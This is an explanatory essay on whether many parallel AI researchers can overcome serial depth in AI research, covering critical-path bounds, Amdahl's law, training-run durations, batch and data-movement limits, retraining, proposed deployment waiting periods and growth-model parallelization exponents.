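# Serial depth in AI research: can many parallel AI researchers replace experiments run one after another?

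## What serial depth means and why it could limit the speed of research

Serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of experiments or computations in which each step must wait for the one before it. In AI research, most experiments are training runs. A researcher changes something, such as the model's architecture, its data or a setting of the training algorithm, then trains the model, measures the result and decides what to try next. A run can take anywhere from minutes to months. If the next experiment depends on the result of that run, adding a second researcher won't make the result arrive sooner.

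The limit matters more now that AI systems do much of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If progress rose in proportion to headcount, a workforce a thousand times larger would finish a decade of research in under four days, yet training one leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues therefore list slow processes such as training runs among the frictions that could hold back a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of hardware. They know of no direct evidence on how much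 these processes would slow it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) also counts the serial depth of experiments among the bottlenecks.

### Experiments and the arrows between them

Draw a dot for each experiment, and an arrow from one experiment to another wherever the other cannot start until the first has finished. Computer scientists use the same kind of graph for programs, with an instruction at each dot. Blumofe and Leiserson (1999), in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, take two numbers from it. The work W is the count of all the dots. The critical path is the longest route along the arrows, and its length is the serial depth D. Width, P, is the number of experiments or researchers working at the same time. If every experiment takes one unit of time, then the elapsed time T obeys

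$$T \ge \max\left(D, \frac{W}{P}\right)$$

because P machines can finish at most P experiments per unit, and because the experiments on the longest path have to go one by one.

An invented project has 12 steps, each with 10 options, one of which works. Each step after the first builds on the option that worked in the step before, and testing an option takes 5 days. There are 120 experiments in all, and the depth is 12. A team with hardware for five experiments at a time needs 24 five-day periods, or 120 days. With hardware for ten, it needs 12 periods, or 60 days. With hardware for a thousand, it still needs 60 days if it proceeds step by step, because each step has only ten experiments to run.

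A shortage of compute and a latency limit both look like slow progress from outside, but they are different problems. The team with five places is short of compute, so more chips would help it immediately. The team with ten has reached the limit set by the chain.

The bound is also fairly tight. Blumofe and Leiserson show that any schedule that never leaves a machine idle while a task is ready finishes within W/P + D, which is at most twice the best possible time. The order of work still matters within that margin. Princeton University's lecture notes *Scheduling Parallel Computations* include an example with ten jobs and two processors, where one poor choice at the fourth step stretches the total from six steps to seven. The processors take up a job that nothing urgent depends on while a longer chain waits, and a laboratory can lose time the same way.

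Latency is the wall-clock time from starting an experiment to getting its result, and throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. More compute can raise throughput without shortening any single experiment. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents improve a small training program, with ten minutes allowed per run on eight H100s (Nvidia chips for AI training). They divided each trial's latency into running, evaluating, queueing and logging. One agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, while ten agents completed 18.15, about eight times as many. But each of the ten finished a trial about every 33 minutes, compared with every 27 minutes for the single agent, because they shared the chips and the queue.

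When experiments run one at a time, the number that can finish in a day is 24 hours divided by the time each one takes. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents for machine-learning competitions, estimates that an agent that waits for each result can test roughly 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on tasks that need heavy computing.

A round is a batch of experiments that start together, before any of their results comes in. Adaptive experimentation means choosing the next experiment based on earlier results, and it is the reason the arrows exist. Ning and colleagues had their agents read a log of earlier trials, including crashes, before proposing a change. In a control run, they withheld the log. Over 200 trials, the agents with the log lowered the model's prediction error by 0.73 percent, and those without it by 0.33 percent. Each condition was run only once, so the ratio is rough, but it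 gives some idea of how much a project loses if it avoids waiting by ignoring what it has already learned.

### Where the waiting happens

Waiting enters AI research at three levels, one inside another.

A training run adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in many small updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Extra chips can process more data for each update, but they cannot compute update 1,001 before update 1,000. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay comparing imaginary companies with different amounts of time and hardware, calculates that a five-year run on 50,000 H100s uses as many chip-hours as a run of a tenth of a year on 2.5 million of them. The short run can replace the long one only if the training spreads efficiently over fifty times as many chips. Some computations may not be possible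 to spread this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) names planning, physical simulation and scientific discovery as areas with problems that parallel architectures cannot solve efficiently.

From one experiment to the next runs the chain of the twelve-step project. Faster training shortens every link of it and removes none.

The widest loop goes from one model generation to the next. An AI system can help design its successor, but the successor can't help with research until it has been trained. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time this loop takes the generation time. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, however small, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, whatever the gain per loop. Growth can still be faster than any exponential.

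Retraining could also take less time than it does now. Forethought (2025) points out in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if a new algorithm needs half the compute for an equally capable model, developers can train that model in half the time. This also assumes that training parallelizes well enough. Some improvements, such as better prompting or more efficient ways of running a finished model, need no retraining.

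### Faster researchers and more of them

Suppose that researchers on the twelve-step project need two days after each round to read the results and design the next step. The project now takes 84 days, with 60 spent waiting and 24 spent thinking. Researchers who think a hundred times faster would cut the thinking to about six hours and finish in just over 60 days. A hundred times as many researchers thinking at the original speed would still take 84 days if they worked round by round, unless they found a way to divide up the thinking.

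The arithmetic is that of Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing went to managing data, and that this housekeeping looked sequential. Designers might halve that share, but would hardly cut it to a third. The housekeeping alone would then cap the gain from parallel machines at five to seven times. Amdahl's paper has no equations; Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual one. If s is the serial share of the job and N the number of processors,

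$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

With s at 10 percent, ten processors give a speedup of 5.3, a hundred give 9.2, and adding more can never give more than 10. The same formula applies to the fast thinkers, with N as the factor by which their thinking speeds up. The part that doesn't speed up takes 60 of the 84 days, or 71 percent, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1.4.

Current AI agents seem to be in a similar position. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents produce 117 computer science papers, from idea to finished text. All three spent most of their wall-clock time on experiments, so faster thinking alone would have saved less than half the time. These were small studies on a single GPU, and running more of the experiments in parallel might have shortened the wait.

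The serial part of a job can also consist of decisions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people share with AI agents. It treats decisions that are new to the agent as the serial part, because a person has to make them. That wait shrinks once AI systems can make the decisions themselves, but a five-day training run still takes five days.

Ord retells a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers work to double computing speed and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. The doublings still have to happen one after another, and they get shorter only if every part of the work speeds up, including the manufacture of the new chips. Ord sees practical limits there.

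Gustafson objected to how people used Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors, even though 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was serial. They did this by solving larger problems on the larger machine, with more grid points but about the same running time, so the parallel work grew while the serial work did not. Similarly, a research laboratory with a hundred times the researchers and the hardware to match could run a hundred twelve-step projects in parallel and finish them all in the time of one. That is a hundredfold gain if AI progress is mostly a large collection of separate questions, but if it depends on a few long chains of experiments, the extra projects do not finish those chains any sooner.

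### Running the branches in advance

A team can also use parallel experiments to shorten a single chain by starting later steps before the earlier ones have finished. On day 1 the team does not know which of the ten options will win step 1, but it can test each of them with all ten options for step 2. The right pair is among those 100 combinations. Six such rounds cover the twelve steps in 30 days. Testing three steps at once takes 1,000 experiments per round and 20 days in total.

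| How the team proceeds | Experiments at once | Experiments in total | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per round, 10 options | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| Two steps per round, 10 options | 100 | 600 | 30 |
| Three steps per round, 10 options | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Three steps per round, 3 options | 27 | 108 | 20 |
| Separable improvements: one round and a confirming run | 120 | 121 | 10 |

In general, covering k steps at once takes (12/k) × 10^k experiments and 60/k days. Each step added to a round multiplies the number of experiments that must run at once by ten, and saves less time than the step before. Doing all twelve at once would take five days and a trillion experiments. A team that looks ahead further than its hardware allows gains nothing. If only 50 experiments can run at once, each round of 100 takes ten days, so the two-step plan takes 60 days, the same as the step-by-step search,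 and uses five times as many experiments.

Better judgment helps researchers search several steps at once far more than extra hardware does. If they can narrow each step to three options, searching three steps at once takes 27 experiments per round and 108 in all. The step-by-step search with ten options needs more experiments and takes three times as long. This assumes that the right option is always among the three. If the researchers include it nine times out of ten, the chance that they never miss it in twelve steps is only 28 percent, and each miss adds at least one more round.

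Parallel researchers also have to identify the best candidate, which is harder when there are a thousand candidates and the measurement is noisy. *AIRA_2* cites earlier experiments on AI agents in machine-learning competitions. When the experimenters picked each agent's final entry by its true test score instead of the validation score available to the agent, the share of entries that won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

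Parallel experiments can most easily replace a chain of serial ones when the improvements are separable, meaning that their benefits do not depend on one another. The team can then test every option for every step on the same starting model in one round of 120 experiments, and use a further run to check that the twelve winners work together. This takes ten days in total. The check is necessary because two changes that each help alone may do the same job or interfere with each other. Judging how separable the real improvements in machine learning have been requires historical evidence.

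Where the improvements do build on one another, a team can run the branches in advance only if it knows at the start what the options for each later step will be, whichever earlier option wins. This is easy for some choices, such as trying ten values of a training setting with each of ten architectures. In other cases, the team thinks of the next experiment only after seeing a result. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that was working on NanoChat, a small language-model training program, and found that a slow method of computing attention (the operation by which the model relates words to one another) was slowing the run. The repair freed time within the fixed budget, and later agents used it to train on more data. A team with plenty of chips could have tried the repair and the extra data together in its first round, but only if somebody had already suspected the attention code.

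Researchers cannot run a branch in advance if nobody can write it down, so running more experiments in parallel does not help. If five of the eleven later steps in the project are of this kind, each of the five has to start a new round. The team then needs at least six rounds, or 30 days, no matter how many researchers or how much hardware it has. If all eleven are of this kind, the minimum is back to 60 days. The team can shorten it only by running faster experiments or by predicting results well enough to plan the next step without waiting for them.

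## How long training runs and experiments take, and what can shorten them

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This has taken about three months for the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists run lengths for models published between 2010 and July 2025. The selection below gives compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

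| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM (540B) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

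The length of a training run depends on more than the total compute it uses. Grok 3 used nine times as much compute as Llama 3.1 but trained for only one day longer, so its developer, xAI, must have had far more computing power running at once. EXAONE 4.0, from LG AI Research, trained for 43 days longer than Grok 3 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

Forethought estimated in March 2025 that a leading training run takes about three months. That fits the top models from 2023 to early 2025 but is less reliable for late 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If runs grew at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days, they would take about five and a half months by December 2026. But GPT-4 took 95 days, and the leading runs of the next two years were hardly longer, so much of the trend comes from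 the short runs of 2020 and 2021. Leading runs in late 2026 could plausibly take anywhere from three to six months.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful behavior more likely. Epoch AI's list has no reinforcement learning runs for language models. Among game-playing systems, training took one day for AlphaZero, 44 days for AlphaStar and 296 days for OpenAI Five, a range too wide to tell us much about language models.

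Companies seldom publish how long their ordinary experiments take, although these experiments use most of the research compute. Denain and Wu report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that before the final run, companies run experiments at various scales and train some models they never release. The public figures come from small studies. Ning and colleagues gave each run ten minutes, and the estimate in *AIRA_2* of 1 to 20 candidates a day implies about one hour to one day each.

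How long a larger experiment takes depends on how a company divides its chips. An experiment with a hundredth of Grok 3's compute would take 90 days on a hundredth of the chips, 9 days on a tenth of them and less than a day on all of them, provided the work still spread efficiently. Ten such experiments would take 9 days whether they ran side by side on a tenth of the chips each or one after another on all of them, so running them one after another is better, because each can draw on the results before it.

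### How long a developer should want a run to be

According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024), training runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end of a longer run. No technical barrier stops a developer from training for a year.

A simple calculation gives the best length. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that the developer commits to its chips and algorithms when the run starts. A later start means better chips and algorithms but less time to use them. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years achieves effective training in proportion to

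$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest sensible run, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

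*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests an earlier version of this model against past runs. The runs fit within all of its upper bounds except the shortest. However, two of the model's assumptions were false, and the data did not support the model. The model is probably safer to use as a rough ceiling on run length than as an account of how companies choose it.

Faster progress shortens the best run. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the same formula would give about six weeks.

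### Why adding chips stops helping

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, compute the gradient (how to change each weight to reduce the model's error), and update the weights. The steps must happen one after another, so a run on D tokens (fragments of words) with B tokens per batch takes D/B steps. To finish sooner, a developer has to take fewer steps or make each step faster.

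Taking fewer steps means using larger batches. A batch is a sample of the training text, and a larger sample gives a more accurate gradient. Past some point the gradient is accurate enough, and doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of steps. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. A common approximation for the number of steps S needed to reach a given quality is

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

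At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps. Batches ten times larger cut the steps by 45 percent, but the chips process 5.5 times as much text. Adding hardware to run even larger batches can cut the remaining steps by at most 9 percent.

The critical batch size seems to grow with the training run. Epoch AI cites a 2024 formula that puts it at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, or about 28 million for a run on 15 trillion tokens. Under this formula, training on ten times as much text takes only 3.4 times as many sequential steps.

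Making each step quicker means dividing it among more chips, and there are several ways to do that:

- In data parallelism, each chip processes part of the batch, and all of them exchange gradients before every update.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next chip. Most chips would sit idle if the developer did not cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through one behind another.
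- In tensor parallelism, the chips share out individual matrix multiplications, and have to synchronize after every one or two.
- Expert parallelism suits models made up of many specialized parts. It places these on different chips and sends each piece of text to a few of them, with an exchange of data at every layer.

Falcon-180B's developers trained it on 4,096 chips, splitting the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices within each layer 8 ways.

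The more finely a developer divides the work, the larger the share of time spent moving data. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ arithmetic operations and 3d² memory reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. Moving data between chips causes a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that with 2024 hardware and three months to train, data movement prevents runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP from using the chips efficiently. Under the formula that allows larger batches, the limit is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

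A company can pay to go past that limit by accepting idle chips. It can't pay to go past the delay in sending a signal from one chip to another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, trace this limit to two chains, one inside the other: batches follow one another, and within each batch the layers follow one another. Suppose a model has N parameters (another word for weights) and n layers, and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. It takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes through every layer forward and then backward, with two matrix multiplications per layer and an exchange after each, so there are 4n exchanges. If one exchange takes time t, then

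$$\text{training time} \ge \frac{20N}{B} \times 4nt = \frac{80\,N\,n\,t}{B}$$

A model of 400 trillion parameters would take at least three months to train on any number of chips, assuming 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds for each exchange of data between chips. Its training would need about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The minimum training time is far shorter for present models. A model with Grok 3's training compute and the same ratio of text to parameters would have about 1.7 trillion parameters, and the formula gives it a minimum of roughly ten hours. No developer could get close to that in practice, because the chips would be waiting for data almost all the time. But Grok 3's 90-day run used less than a fiftieth of the compute at which Epoch AI expects serious losses in a three-month run, so a developer with more chips could probably have shortened it considerably. The run's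 length therefore reflects a shortage of compute, and a choice about how to use it, more than a limit on serial speed.

Newer chips shorten some parts of a training step more than others. Epoch AI found that communication delay had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Nvidia's H100 does arithmetic faster than the older A100, but its largest efficient training run is smaller because its memory and connections did not improve as much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to allow at most a hundredfold increase in the size of training runs. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers.

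Reinforcement learning adds more work that must happen in sequence within each training step. A language model writes one token at a time, and an agent on a long task also has to wait for the programs it runs. Suppose each attempt takes an hour, made up of 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second and 27 minutes of running programs. More chips allow thousands of attempts at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. If the training algorithm waits for a fresh set of attempts before each of 1,000 updates, the run takes six weeks, or more than a year if each attempt takes ten hours.

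Developers can reduce this wait by updating the model on attempts that began with slightly older weights. This keeps the chips busy, but training can become unstable if those weights are too far behind the current ones.

### Answers without a full run

Researchers judge ideas mainly with proxy experiments, and rarely with a full training run. They train small models with and without the change, then use a scaling law, a formula fitted to results from models of several sizes, to predict what a large run would show. With a standard ratio of text to parameters, a proxy that uses a thousandth of a full run's compute has about a thirtieth as many parameters and trains on about a thirtieth as much text. At the same batch size, it needs about a thirtieth as many sequential training steps.

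The prediction fails if the benefit changes with scale. In an invented example, the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^−0.050 under the old method and as 0.95 × C^−0.045 under the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the proxy's. In the proxy, the new method's removable error is 5 percent lower. At 100 times the compute it is only 2.8 percent lower, and at about 28,500 times the two methods are equal. That is roughly the ratio of Grok 3's compute to that of a 10²² FLOP run. Experiments at several sizes would reveal the trend, but the larger ones take longer, and the team can't trust the small ones until the larger ones finish.

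Some problems, such as congestion among thousands of chips, don't arise in small runs, and some capabilities appear only in large models. The scaling laws also have gaps. Epoch AI found little solid published research on how the best batch size and number of layers change as models grow, though it suspected that leading companies had private results.

Even a correct prediction of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful the model will be. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, treats these as separate problems in a growth model. *Transfer* is the share of a small-scale gain that survives in the measurements of a large run, and *validity* is how well those measurements track real value. Companies can check transfer each time they scale something up, but checking validity takes real use. The baseline therefore assumes that AI systems' judgment of transfer improves by 3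 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and their judgment of validity by 0.5. On these assumptions, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work arrives in February 2029. If both improve by 3, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. The inputs are guesses, but the difference between the two dates comes entirely from how quickly AI systems get better at judging which measurements track real value.

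Stopping weak experiments early also saves time, because a team that drops a run once it has clearly fallen behind can use the chips for something else. But the best run still has to finish, and the team may drop a change that starts slowly and would have helped later in the run.

Starting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from an earlier point in its training, skips the steps before that point. This works well for testing a new reinforcement learning method but badly for testing a new architecture, which the old weights may not fit. Developers can use the same shortcut for products. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, built GPT-5 by scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. A new pretraining run of several months, with the later stages still to follow, would have taken too long.

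### Two answers from one model of retraining

Developers can use an efficiency gain to train a better model or to finish a training run sooner. Forethought uses this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion, and gets two very different answers.

The first comes from a short theoretical argument. Forethought's median estimate is that, once AI systems do all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. If each cycle consists of improving the software and then retraining the AI on it, both stages must take half as long for the pace of the whole cycle to double. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the time for the first stage. A sixth, used to train an equally good model with half the compute, halves the time for the second. Needing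 six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration about 20 percent slower. If one doubling were enough without retraining, needing a second would make the acceleration twice as slow.

The second answer comes from a spreadsheet in which developers have just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, and the resulting AI can do all AI research. In one version, every software improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining, and the AI researchers improve only as total effective training grows. Forethought counts the months until capability becomes infinite, a mathematical endpoint that stands in for whatever real limit would come first.

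| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day initial run | Months with retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the middle row, retraining increases the time from 5 months to 16. The different starting number explains little of the gap between the two answers. By the theoretical argument, three doublings would become four, increasing the time by a third, while in the spreadsheet the time more than triples.

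Forethought explains this by the length of training runs when the explosion begins. In the theoretical argument, developers keep shortening their runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would be down to about ten days by the time software improves ten times as fast as today. The spreadsheet starts at that tenfold pace with the 100-day run just finished, so new training makes little difference until it outweighs a large stock of old training. After 60 days, each unit of new training is worth four original units, but the effective total has grown only 1.6-fold. By day 200 it has grown 13-fold. With a 30-day initial run, the old stock matters less, and retraining roughly doubles the time.

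Part of the remaining slowdown probably comes from having less compute for research rather than from waiting. The version with retraining gives only half of the compute to the search for better algorithms, which could by itself double the time in a model where research speed depends on compute.

Developers did not shorten their runs between 2020 and 2025, which counts against the theoretical argument's assumption. But the spreadsheet assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every month, and at that pace the best run length is about six weeks, so a company that kept to 100 days would be making a mistake. If developers adjust late but quickly, the result should fall between the last two columns of the table. Neither column includes gains that need no retraining.

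### Waiting on purpose

Developers could also deliberately lengthen the time between model generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legally barring companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter on the essay that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

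In two models, such a wait delays AI milestones by weeks or months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The results are similar partly because both analyses use the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs.

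The total delay can exceed a single wait because each generation has its own wait, and a late start on one delays the next. The delay stays modest because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day promise as far too small, and supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, follow once AI starts to drive its own improvement. If research stopped completely for 14 days in each of those generations, the delay would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure of 37.

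Delaying a pretraining run slows progress even less if other research continues, because researchers can use the time to find better algorithms for the later run. Lifland's model gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days from Anthropic's six-week postponement, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low.

Longer waits slow progress most when progress is fastest. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan models a rule under which researchers may use only AI systems from a fixed number of months earlier. The scenario runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and with the same compute, the final model makes research ten times as fast as the first. Using a model that is a tenth of that range behind the newest therefore cuts research speed by 21 percent, and using one that is half the range behind cuts it by 68 percent.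 Early on, capability rises slowly, so even an old model is nearly as good as the newest, but near the end the same lag in months puts researchers much further behind. Gan finds that a 21-month lag delays milestones by at most 12 months.

The added months do not always make the outcome safer. In Gan's model they come late, when the AI systems in use are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, the lag's effect on that probability ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

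The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of X days, at first 10 and perhaps later 90, counted from the day a company files a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor. Training could continue during the wait. A company that filed checkpoints regularly would always have one that had just cleared the wait, so its researchers would work with a model X days old instead of waiting X days at the end of each run.

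The AI Futures Project expects limiting research compute to have more effect than a wait of this length. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine a cap with a lag if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

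## Growth models of research done by many AI copies

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion mostly rest on an equation that economists use to relate the pace of innovation to the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure A by the compute needed for a given result. If the algorithms of 2025 need a third as much compute as those of 2024, A has tripled. E is effective research labor, which counts a faster or more capable researcher as several ordinary ones. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given workforce can sustain. The parallelization exponent,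 λ, determines how much extra researchers speed up progress.

If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Trammell explains that the gain should be smaller because researchers may duplicate each other's work. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can build a second factory and produce twice as many goods, but a laboratory that doubles everything may make the same discovery twice, and the second adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

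Fifty times as many researchers produce about five times the research input at λ = 0.4 and more than fifteen times at λ = 0.7. This gap widens as the workforce grows.

| Researchers multiplied by | Research input at λ = 0.4 | Research input at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 4.8 times | 15.5 times |
| 1,000 | 16 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 | 251 times | 15,849 times |

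Once AI systems do all the research, E rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If E is proportional to A, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort.

Software can also improve by making each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues use the same equation for this by treating a gain in capability as a proportional gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. In its model, efficiency gains add AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays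 fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth in this type of model. Such growth therefore depends on finding useful work for ever more researchers at once.

### Where the values of λ come from

Economists estimate the returns to research by comparing inputs, such as spending or the number of researchers, with outputs, such as patents or productivity. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used published papers as a proxy for research input, and for output they had a single average growth rate of software quality in each field.

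An average growth rate can tell us something about r but very little about λ. If software improves at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } E}$$

Any value of λ fits the data as long as β changes with it. Averaged over the three fields, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With λ at 1.40, fifty times as many researchers would give 239 times the research input, as if no two of them ever did the same work and each made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right.

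The ratio r is uncertain too. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models are the only case where the 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers. Software efficiency had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year and the combined inputs at about 1.15, which puts r just below 1. Both estimates for language models leave out some of the research that contributed to progress. For example, residual connections came from computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research that does not appear in its budget.

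λ would still matter if r were known. Chan and colleagues start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and, with λ at 1.40, find that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 1.5 years. With the same r, their method gives 2.7 years if λ is 0.7 and 4.5 years if λ is 0.4. These figures leave out the jump at the moment of automation, when the workforce might grow a thousandfold and research input might rise 16-fold or 126-fold, depending on λ (see the table above).

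Because the data are so weak, modelers have to choose a value for λ. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used 0.7 in a 2023 model of how AI comes to automate the economy. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ to 0.1, so that fifty times the researchers give only 1.5 times the research input, delays full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings. A commenter who tried other settings found a delay of two or three years. Both figures cover only the time until full automation, and the number of researchers would increase most after that.

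### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress at any speed, however small λ is. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to produce robots more cheaply and would take a year to double its productivity. With λ at 0.7, 5.5 million times as many engineers would do it in ten minutes. With λ at 0.4, it would take about 630 billion times as many. But a real team would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and could not do that in ten minutes however many engineers it had.

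Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the far larger labor inputs of an intelligence explosion, partly because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

The twelve-step project described earlier illustrates how a constant λ can mislead. Suppose the team tests all ten options at every step. Running one experiment at a time, it needs 600 days. With more hardware, it can test the options for a step in parallel. With still more, it can work on several steps at once, provided it can write down the later options in advance.

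| Experiments at once | Days to finish | λ over this range |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | From 600 to 60 | 1.00 |
| From 10 to 100 | From 60 to 30 | 0.30 |
| From 100 to 1,000 | From 30 to 20 | 0.18 |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | From 20 to 15 | 0.12 |

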